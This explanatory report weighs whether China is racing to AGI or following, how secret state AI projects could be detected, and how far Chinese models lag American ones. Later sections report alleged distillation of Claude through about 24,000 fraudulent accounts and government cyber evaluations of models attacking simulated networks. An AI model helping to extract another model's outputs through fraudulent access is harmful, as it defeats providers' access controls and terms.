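# China's state AI effort: frontrunner or fast follower, and how to judge secret projects from open evidence

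## What do "frontrunner", "fast follower" and "secret state project" mean?

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. The Chinese government has long treated AI as a strategic priority, and its 2017 New-Generation AI Development Plan was an early landmark, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Berlin research institute MERICS. People disagree about what the government wants from AI. Some think it is trying to reach the most advanced AI before the United States does. Others think it is content to let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then copy them, make them cheaper and spread them. Some also suspect that the visible companies are only part of the effort and that the government is running a large project in secret, which is much harder to test.

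### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires "human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks". *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loosely defines AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can, which is more demanding. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that the usual Chinese translation of AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who calls for it may only mean a chatbot that can handle many kinds of request.

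An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by having a computer process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning processing capacity, most of which comes from specialised chips. The leading developers link these chips into clusters, and by early 2025 American companies were working with clusters on the scale of 100,000 chips.

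Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models that anyone can download, run and customise. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which calls them "open-source". This makes Chinese AI unusually easy for outsiders to examine. However, the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes officials discussing limits on models that companies had not yet released. The models that outsiders can download therefore show the minimum Chinese developers can do, and unreleased models may be more capable.

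### Who develops AI in China

In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) sums up the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The enterprises are mostly private. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began as a hedge fund's project. Moonshot, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, and Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes GLM.

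The state steers these companies partly by announcing what it wants. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford, explains that the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, sets technology targets and indicates which tools officials will use to meet them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, state bodies then build computing centres, fund research programmes and set standards, while companies are responsible for turning breakthroughs into working systems at scale.

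The state also invests. In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). That figure covers the whole market, not just AI developers, and the money flows through national funds, local vehicles, state firms and privately managed funds whose goals may differ.

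A state investor does not necessarily get much say either. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found in company records that two state telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, were among the backers of a vehicle that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the round. If it holds the same share of the vehicle, it indirectly owns about 1.3 per cent of the company. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had kept control of the firm through an earlier round in 2026 and had repeatedly told investors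 that he remained committed to AGI.

The state has far more power to stop a company than its shareholdings suggest. Some of that power comes from routine licensing. Baidu, the search company, had a demo of its chatbot ready in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. By early 2026 the regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked bodies, according to Harvard D3, an institute at Harvard.

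Other restrictions concern what may leave the country:

- **Ownership.** In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.
- **Technology.** In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, lists a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and possible limits on models with 2 trillion parameters or more. Foreigners could still use such models through an online connection, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. Days later DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China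 won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).
- **People.** Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before they travel abroad, and the requirement now reaches some executives' spouses and children, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by Bloomberg. Since September 2026 the authorities can also bar from leaving anyone they deem a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

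These powers let officials control release, ownership and movement. Officials can stop an engineer from travelling, but that doesn't mean they decide what the engineer trains.

State-backed research institutes are closer to government. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, is backed by the city government and the national science and education ministries. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, returned to China from a post at the University of California, Los Angeles. Officials can set the research task of an institute like this, fund the work, and end it by withdrawing the funding.

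Provinces and cities carry out central policy, but they also compete with each other for talent and investment, as Yu stresses. The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in the south, put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local supply chains. Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai have all run programmes with AGI in the title. The central leadership can direct local officials through targets and promotions, which the Party controls. Because mayors depend on the Party for promotion, they also have good reason to give an ordinary industrial scheme a fashionable name, so a city's AGI plan is only weak evidence of an order from the top.

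The state owns the big telecom operators, which run much of the country's computing infrastructure, and the Party chooses their chiefs. When Premier Li Qiang visited them around the start of 2025, he urged them to make better use of their compute. Because the state owns them, such an instruction carries more weight than it would at Alibaba.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission. The Party can therefore set the PLA's AI tasks and funding without going through the civilian ministries that supervise other AI developers. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, companies and universities serve military as well as civilian needs, and a PLA unit that wants an AI system may buy it from a firm or university laboratory instead of building it.

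### Ability, intention and control

With so many actors, a sentence that begins "China wants" or "China is racing" nearly always leaves out information. The question of whether China is racing to AGI covers what Chinese developers can do, what the country's leaders want, and who is in charge of the work, and each part has its own evidence. ChinaTalk considers only intent, not capability, and objects that the question's wording "assumes a monolith where none exists".

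If Moonshot released a model equal to the best American one, that would be good evidence of ability but very weak evidence of what Xi Jinping wants, because a start-up has its own commercial reasons to make a strong model. It also wouldn't show whether any official had chosen the project or merely allowed it. Liang's devotion to AGI is evidence of what one founder wants. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* attributes the goal of AGI in a single sentence to DeepSeek, other companies, institutes and the national government. Those are separate claims, and analysts disagree about the one concerning the government. The Jamestown Foundation considers AGI central to Party planning, while CNAS finds that it is becoming a higher priority but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

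State control also has to be judged as of a particular date, because a government could leave its companies alone for years and take charge only once one of them came near to AGI. The rules on exports and travel would help it do so, since they keep models and people within its reach. But they would be just as useful to a government that only wanted to protect a valuable industry, so they are weak evidence of intent.

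### Leading, following and being held back

A frontrunner is a state that aims to reach the most advanced AI first and commits resources to that aim. Both are necessary, because a government can talk about winning without committing resources, and a large AI budget may go on hospital software. Observers would expect a frontrunner to gather scarce chips into a few very large clusters, bring strong researchers together on one goal, and fund work that brings no early commercial return. China calls this approach *juguo tizhi*, or whole-nation mobilisation, and has a precedent for it in its atomic bomb programme. ChinaTalk similarly suggests that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a shift in policy.

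A fast follower lets others make the costly first advances, then quickly copies them, makes them cheaper and spreads them. If China is one, we would expect its models to arrive some months after the foreign ones they resemble, at a lower price, and its official programmes to focus on adoption in factories, schools and clinics. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists espionage, leaked weights, clever training on older hardware, and distillation, in which developers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, as the ways of catching up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported distillation of their models, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among the three Chinese laboratories it held responsible. Brookings thinks distillation only partly explains Chinese performance, because the same laboratories publish real innovations of their own. Such innovation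 is compatible with being a fast follower, since the term describes where a country chooses to spend.

Whether following is sensible depends on how easy it will remain to catch up and whether a short lead could prove decisive, as it might if AI progressed to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Nobody yet knows the answer to either question. A leader who expected catching up to be hard and a short lead to be decisive would be reckless to follow. But a leader who thought of AI as something like electricity, which American Affairs calls perhaps the most influential Chinese view, would see little point in paying to be first.

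A constrained frontrunner is a state that wants to lead but lacks the means, so from outside it looks like a fast follower. Both would produce efficient models on limited chips and arrive late, so neither efficiency nor lag distinguishes them. How a state responds when more chips become available is better evidence. A constrained frontrunner should buy them quickly and use them for training, while a state content to follow would use them to serve customers or not buy them at all. Spending on domestic chipmaking, the bottleneck in this case, also fits a constrained frontrunner, although a government that only feared foreign sanctions would spend in the same way.

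Something like this experiment has already happened. American export controls and thinner finances keep Chinese companies from matching their rivals on compute, and Brookings attributes China's approach partly to that necessity and partly to policy. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to do that, but a government might if it expected the race to last many years and wanted chips that no foreigner could cut off. The episode is therefore evidence against a Chinese sprint, but much weaker evidence against a long-term ambition to lead.

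The labels also leave out which kind of AI progress a country is pursuing. Brookings describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, where the United States may be the follower. Some Chinese researchers believe that AGI will come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever larger language models. A state that took their advice could be aiming to be the frontrunner without building the giant cluster that outsiders are looking for.

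### Degrees of secrecy

A secret state project is a government-directed AI effort whose existence, scale or purpose someone deliberately conceals. The word "secret" covers very different situations.

The mildest kind of secret project is a known project with hidden details. Outsiders know that it exists and roughly what it is for, but not its budget, chips or results. Ordinary companies keep such secrets too, often imperfectly. For example, DeepSeek had not disclosed the terms of its latest funding when its investors' names appeared in registration records. For a project of this kind, the analyst's job is to estimate its size.

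A known institution with a hidden purpose is harder to identify. For example, a telecom operator could openly build a data centre for cloud customers, then use it half the time to train a model for the army. Satellite pictures would show the building and company accounts would include its cost, but neither would show that the army was using it. Evidence of purpose has to come from other sources, such as who works there, what they publish or stop publishing, and who pays.

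A state may also hide the fact that a project exists. The analyst then has no name to look up, and has to look for chips that were made or imported but that no known user has, electricity with no known customer, and able researchers who drop out of sight. Finding nothing is evidence against a project only to the extent that a real one would have left something to find.

How easily a secret project can be hidden depends above all on its size, so a small military programme and a hidden attempt at AGI need different evidence. A PLA unit that wants software to sort drone footage or draft reports can download an open-weight model and adapt it on a modest number of chips in an existing building. Such programmes are easy to hide, and they are plausible given the ambition MERICS describes to modernise the armed forces with AI. The traces to look for are small, such as tenders, contracts and technical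 papers. With present methods, an attempt to reach AGI before the American companies would need computing power, buildings, electricity and scarce talent on the same scale as theirs.

A contract for military software is therefore almost no evidence of a hidden AGI project, and failing to find an unexplained giant data centre does little to rule out secret military software. The two kinds of project would be harder to tell apart if the state borrowed compute from known companies instead of building its own, because the data centres would be known and only their use would be hidden. The same is true if AGI turns out to need far less compute than the American companies are planning for, since an attempt could then be small enough to hide in the same places as military software.

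## Who said China is racing to AGI, and on what evidence?

The dispute took its present form on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its annual report. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and the commission is known for hawkish proposals. The top recommendation of the report's 32, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters the same day that "China is racing towards AGI."

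The idea was already familiar in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to the period after ChatGPT's release, when the prospect of AGI began to worry senior Biden administration officials. Policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for a long time. These ideas explain why an American would fear a Chinese AGI project, whether or not one existed, but none of them is an observation about China.

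### What the Commission's report contains

The recommendation appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The commissioners wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and funding, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves a project's orders to the front of the queue. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so it isn't clear what China was supposed to be racing towards.

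The chapter's account of Chinese AI, about 25 pages long, describes a government that takes the technology seriously, with a plan to lead the world by 2030, heavy investment in chips, and an army that buys AI for drones and surveillance. A government racing to AGI would do most of these things, but so would one that wanted better factories and weapons, so they are weak evidence of which goal China has.

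The commissioners also thought that China was behind. They described its AI record as one of "mixed success" and said the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. Industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said two years, although some analysts thought the best Chinese models had nearly reached GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a lag is evidence about China's ability, and a state trying to lead would also lag if it were constrained. The way the work was organised is more useful evidence of whether China was racing. Some 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of Baidu complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. A state racing to build AGI would probably have stopped this waste.

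Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected on the day of publication in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and therefore no support for Helberg's statement. The technology chapter supports his objection. Its pages on Chinese AI cover chips, cloud computing, models, data and weapons, but never mention AGI. Lovely did undercount the report's endnotes. He counted 344 in the whole report, but this chapter alone has 626.

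Lovely also collected technical mistakes, such as a mention of "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes are a reason to doubt the commissioners' technical judgement, but they aren't evidence of what Xi Jinping wants.

His claim was narrower than his headline. "I'm not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI," he wrote. He asked why the report didn't include solid evidence, if there was any. When readers pressed him, he went further and argued that the Commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing evidence that China was not rushing.

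That argument works only if the Commission looked for evidence. Its staff drew on a hearing in February 2024, conversations with experts and open sources. Helberg co-chaired the hearing, where Luong (2024), an analyst at CSET, testified about investment, the institutions behind commercial AI, and regulation. Such inquiries would find subsidies and start-ups but could easily miss a decision by the leadership to pursue AGI. The gap in the report is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Helberg's confidence was justified, but only weak evidence that the claim is false.

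Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. The Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong and Martina, 2024), also gives no evidence for his statement, though it mentions that he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company. He may have known something he could not publish, but outsiders cannot weigh such evidence.

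Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, made a more modest case a few months later. He told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. This argument hardly depends on whether China is racing. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, Americans should want to be first even if China is in no hurry. A Chinese race would add urgency, which would give the United States a reason to accept risks it would refuse if it had more time.

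A later USCC research paper, *Two Loops* (2026), repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on how Chinese companies spread open models through industry and gather data from the factories that use them. It warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if controls on computing power for training succeed.

### One traveller's report, retold

People who doubted that there was a race could soon cite Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University and founder of several companies. He spent about three weeks in China in the autumn of 2024 and described the trip on his podcast, Manifold. In Beijing he met prominent venture capitalists and technologists, and he reported "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States could do would stop China's rise. The people he met expected China to manage the AI training it needed and not to fall "way behind" in the race for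 AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI). Hsu added that there were national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the electricity. He said China might not fully catch up, and might wait years for the most advanced chipmaking machines, but people weren't very worried.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, summarised the episode in a comment on Lovely's article, and Lovely pasted the comment beneath the original. Gwern described the quiet confidence as apathy, and said China would let the Americans spend their money, catch up a few years later and make the profits. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race," Gwern wrote. On 25 November, Larks (2024) reposted most of the comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. The title refers to a national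 strategy, although the original claim was about a mood among investors and scientists.

Three days later a commenter called 1a3orn put the summary next to the transcript and called Gwern a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu. Lovely then passed on four clarifications from Hsu himself. The versions compare as follows:

| Subject | Hsu on the podcast | Gwern's summary | Hsu's clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
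| Scientific culture | "Mafia-like" careerism in universities holds back deep conceptual work, and is growing in the West too; applied science and big experiments do well | Science is "mafia"-like and avoids daring leaps, but is very good at follow-up work | The West has the same problem; China does pursue obvious breakthroughs in a coordinated way, including in AI |
| Confidence | China will not fall far behind in AI | China can catch up a few years later | The confidence extends to AI |
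| State effort | National plans for data centres, chips and power | No interest or investment in an arms race | Government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier in AI, AGI and ASI |
| Belief in AGI | Washington misjudged how soon AGI would arrive | Nobody will risk a billion-dollar training run without clear backing from the top | Few "doomers or singularitarians", least of all in top government posts |

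Gwern's summary is partly accurate. Hsu did describe people who were not frightened by the American lead, and he did think that few senior officials expected AGI to transform the world soon. Both would help explain why a state might not race to AGI. But the summary left out the national plans, which were the most direct information about the state in Hsu's remarks on AI. It also added the missing Manhattan Project, the billion-dollar training run and a claim that leaders cared more about Taiwan and demographics, none of which appear in those remarks. Gwern may have had good grounds for each, but the comment introduced them with "Hsu explains that", so readers would have taken them for things Hsu had learned on his trip.

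The correction does not support Helberg's claim, because a government that plans to "stay at the frontier" may want to be first or may be content to come a close second. Hsu's wording does rule out the idea that China isn't trying to keep up.

Fewer people seem to have noticed the correction than the summary. On the forum, Larks's post had a score of 129, against 6 for the comparison with the transcript and 5 for Hsu's clarifications. Gwern later turned the comment into an essay, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, about what an American victory would achieve. The essay keeps the premise that only one side is racing but leaves out the summary of Hsu that had been offered as evidence for it. The "fast follow" label also spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says "some observers" use it for a Chinese plan, though the plan's first step is to work hard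 to catch up in chip production, which is closer to what Hsu reported.

### The argument after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to make many people revise their opinion of Chinese AI. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused Lovely, Gwern and others of having underestimated China and of refusing to admit it. Lovely replied that his original point stood, because he had only said that the Commission gave no evidence. He conceded that part of Gwern's comment had held up less well, and thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. But he did not think a strong model from one company showed that "China" was racing. By his standard the United States wasn't racing either, since companies were doing the racing there, with varying levels of government support.

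When his critic asked what would change his mind, Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as the government concentrating large amounts of compute in projects it had nationalised or contracted. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a single Chinese collective controls almost half of the country's AI compute and receives over 80 per cent of its new chips. The critic rejected this test, arguing that there was a race because China had caught up, whether or not the state had centralised anything.

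The critic was talking about ability, while Lovely was talking about a state's commitment to reach AGI first. Lovely's test could miss a government that raced for some time before taking such a dramatic step, or that took the step in secret. It is still more useful than the critic's for judging a state, because it specifies something an outsider could look for.

### What visitors and insiders can know

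Gwern wrote that Hsu had met people from government as well as investors and researchers. Hsu's own list of the quietly confident includes academic scientists, technologists, investors, venture capitalists and business people, but no officials. He may have met some and not mentioned it, since he said repeatedly that he had to protect confidences. An investor knows whether start-ups can raise money and whether founders are excited about AGI, but is unlikely to know what the Politburo has decided. He also has a commercial reason to sound confident about Chinese technology.

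Hsu told a story on the same podcast that shows the limits of such testimony. While he lectured on black holes at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a portrait of Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, hung on the wall. Hsu asked the professors about Yu's bomb design, though as far as he knew none of them did classified work, and then remarked that in his profession "there's no telling who knows what". The state had kept Yu's identity secret for about 30 years, so a visitor who talked to physicists at the Academy in the 1970s could have wrongly concluded that China had no such scientist.

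The value of a traveller's report therefore depends on the kind of project. If Beijing had openly mobilised the country for AGI in 2024, taking chips from companies and drafting their best engineers, venture capitalists would have been among the first to complain, so their calm is evidence against an open mobilisation. It is almost no evidence against a small secret project, because they would have been just as calm if one had existed, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one. Such reports also go out of date. Hsu warned that even a leading expert on China who had stopped paying attention ten years earlier would now be badly wrong, and his own trip came two months before R1.

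Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, returned from two weeks in China with a similar impression of considerable competence but little money or will for a race. Most people he asked did not know what might change that. One suggestion was a high-profile AI project led by the US government. If that is right, the Commission's proposal, which was meant to help the US win a race with China, could help to start one. Todd's account adds only a little to the earlier traveller's if both spent their time with the same sort of founders and investors.

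Insiders know more, but often about a narrower subject. Liang Wenfeng's assurances in 2026 that he remained committed to AGI are close to direct testimony about one founder's aims, but he gave them to people he was raising money from. The restrictions on foreign travel may make it harder to get testimony from company insiders.

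## How far behind the best American models are Chinese ones?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this from scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December Anthropic was selling a better model, Fable 5.2, which had 368 points.

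Most other measurements from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version that covers only cybersecurity. Two governments also test Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the model that Zhipu released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking skills. It published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and updated it with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

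| Measured by | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

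Several of these figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best downloadable models are Chinese. But a strong Chinese model would not count among the downloadable ones if its maker only sold access to it online.

### How a score becomes a number of months

Raschka measures a model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. The American record rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, only 14 points less than Kimi, but its lag was 177 days, 84 days longer than Kimi's. Those 84 days are the interval between two Claude models.

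The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The company had unveiled the model on 23 October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), and the lag on that date was 52 days.

CAISI combines tests of very different difficulty using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then scales them so that each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher.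 On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The same difference in ability amounts to fewer months of lag when the leading models are improving faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and champions open models, compares models in *The state of open source AI* (2026) by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the length doubled twice as fast for closed models, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.2 months.

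A lag measured in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he estimated that Moonshot's July model was at least four months behind, and more probably six. That was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

Extending the trend is also risky. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated a shrinking gap and forecast parity on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

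### Why the answer depends on the test

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and CAISI added others, including private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions may turn up in the model's training data.

GLM-5.2 compares much better with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, on a public test than on a private one. On a public set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it scored 97.8 per cent, slightly more than Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 per cent. This is partly because the mathematics test is too easy to separate good models from better ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, also found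 open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, which is a reason to check its choices. It settled on its list of tests before it saw the results and gave five fields equal weight, but a different weighting would give a different lag. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer simulated attacks and trusted those results less.

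Easy tests also make it hard to compare models over longer periods, because new models eventually all score close to full marks. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore sets the best result of each era at 100. On that scale, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

A Chinese company can be ahead of its American rivals in web design and half a year behind in hacking, so the gap depends on which skill is tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a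 company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, K3 didn't take full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

### Unreleased American models

Public scores understate the American lead, because the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected cyber defenders, because it could build working attacks on software by itself. Raschka's method leaves out models like this one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 had comparable skills five months after the announcement. Those five months don't include the time Anthropic had the model before announcing it. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models,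 which would narrow the gap. Outsiders cannot measure how much unreleased models on either side change it.

### Models trained on other models' answers

Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and get some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the queries. The model's score can therefore be a poor guide to what its developer could have done alone.

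The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic concedes that distillation is a common and legitimate way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) described the quarrel as part of a wider dispute over what counts as theft and what is normal industry practice.

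A second accusation came from the White House in July, when the official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out, which is hardly enough time to train so large a model from scratch. Any copying from Fable 5 therefore probably affected only the last stages of training, in which developers refine a model's answers. thezvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the American models in this refinement than in the basic training before it.

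The Decoder took K3's poor hacking results as support for the copying accusation, because nobody can copy answers that Claude refuses to give. However, a few months later K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated attacks, so refusals were at most a temporary obstacle. Zhipu was not on Anthropic's February list, yet its models lag by a similar amount. Either Zhipu copies too, or a company can get this close to the best American models without much copying.

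The Chinese government rejected the July accusation and insisted that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). The denial was general and did not explain how Moonshot trained K3. The researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

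Anthropic has a commercial interest here. Axios noted that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and ranked above it in a general comparison of text answers. The account records are Anthropic's own, so outsiders cannot check them. Still, the company gave specific numbers and named its rivals, and some distillation probably took place. It is unknown how much of the Chinese models' performance comes from it.

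### Following by choice or by necessity

A constrained frontrunner and a follower by choice would both release strong models a few months late, so the delay is about equally likely under either claim (a likelihood ratio close to one). Distillation doesn't distinguish them either, since a follower would use it to save money and a constrained frontrunner would use it to save chips.

A lag of three months shows that Chinese companies aren't waiting to see what works before they start, because K3's basic training must have begun well before Fable 5 came out. But a fast follower also has to start early, so this doesn't show that they are frontrunners.

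How a developer uses additional chips is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a constrained frontrunner would put most of them into training four times out of five, and a follower by choice two times out of five. Seeing most of the chips go into training would then double the odds that the developer is a constrained frontrunner. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports an allegation that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the allegation, but he isn't a neutral witness, because Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China. If the allegation is true, Moonshot took a considerable risk to get chips and used them for training, as a company that wanted to lead would do. The Chinese government, by contrast, limited imports of the H200 when it could have had more. Together, these suggest that China has ambitious companies under a state with other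 priorities, so neither label describes the whole country.

Chips may not be the only constraint. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. If DeepSeek puts most of its nearly $16 billion in new funding into larger training runs, a lack of money was probably holding it back. Spending it on cheaper services instead would suggest that the company is content to follow.

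The best sign of a state sprint would be that scarce chips were concentrated in one or two developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. That is evidence against a sprint, although a government that expected a long contest might deliberately keep several competitors in business.

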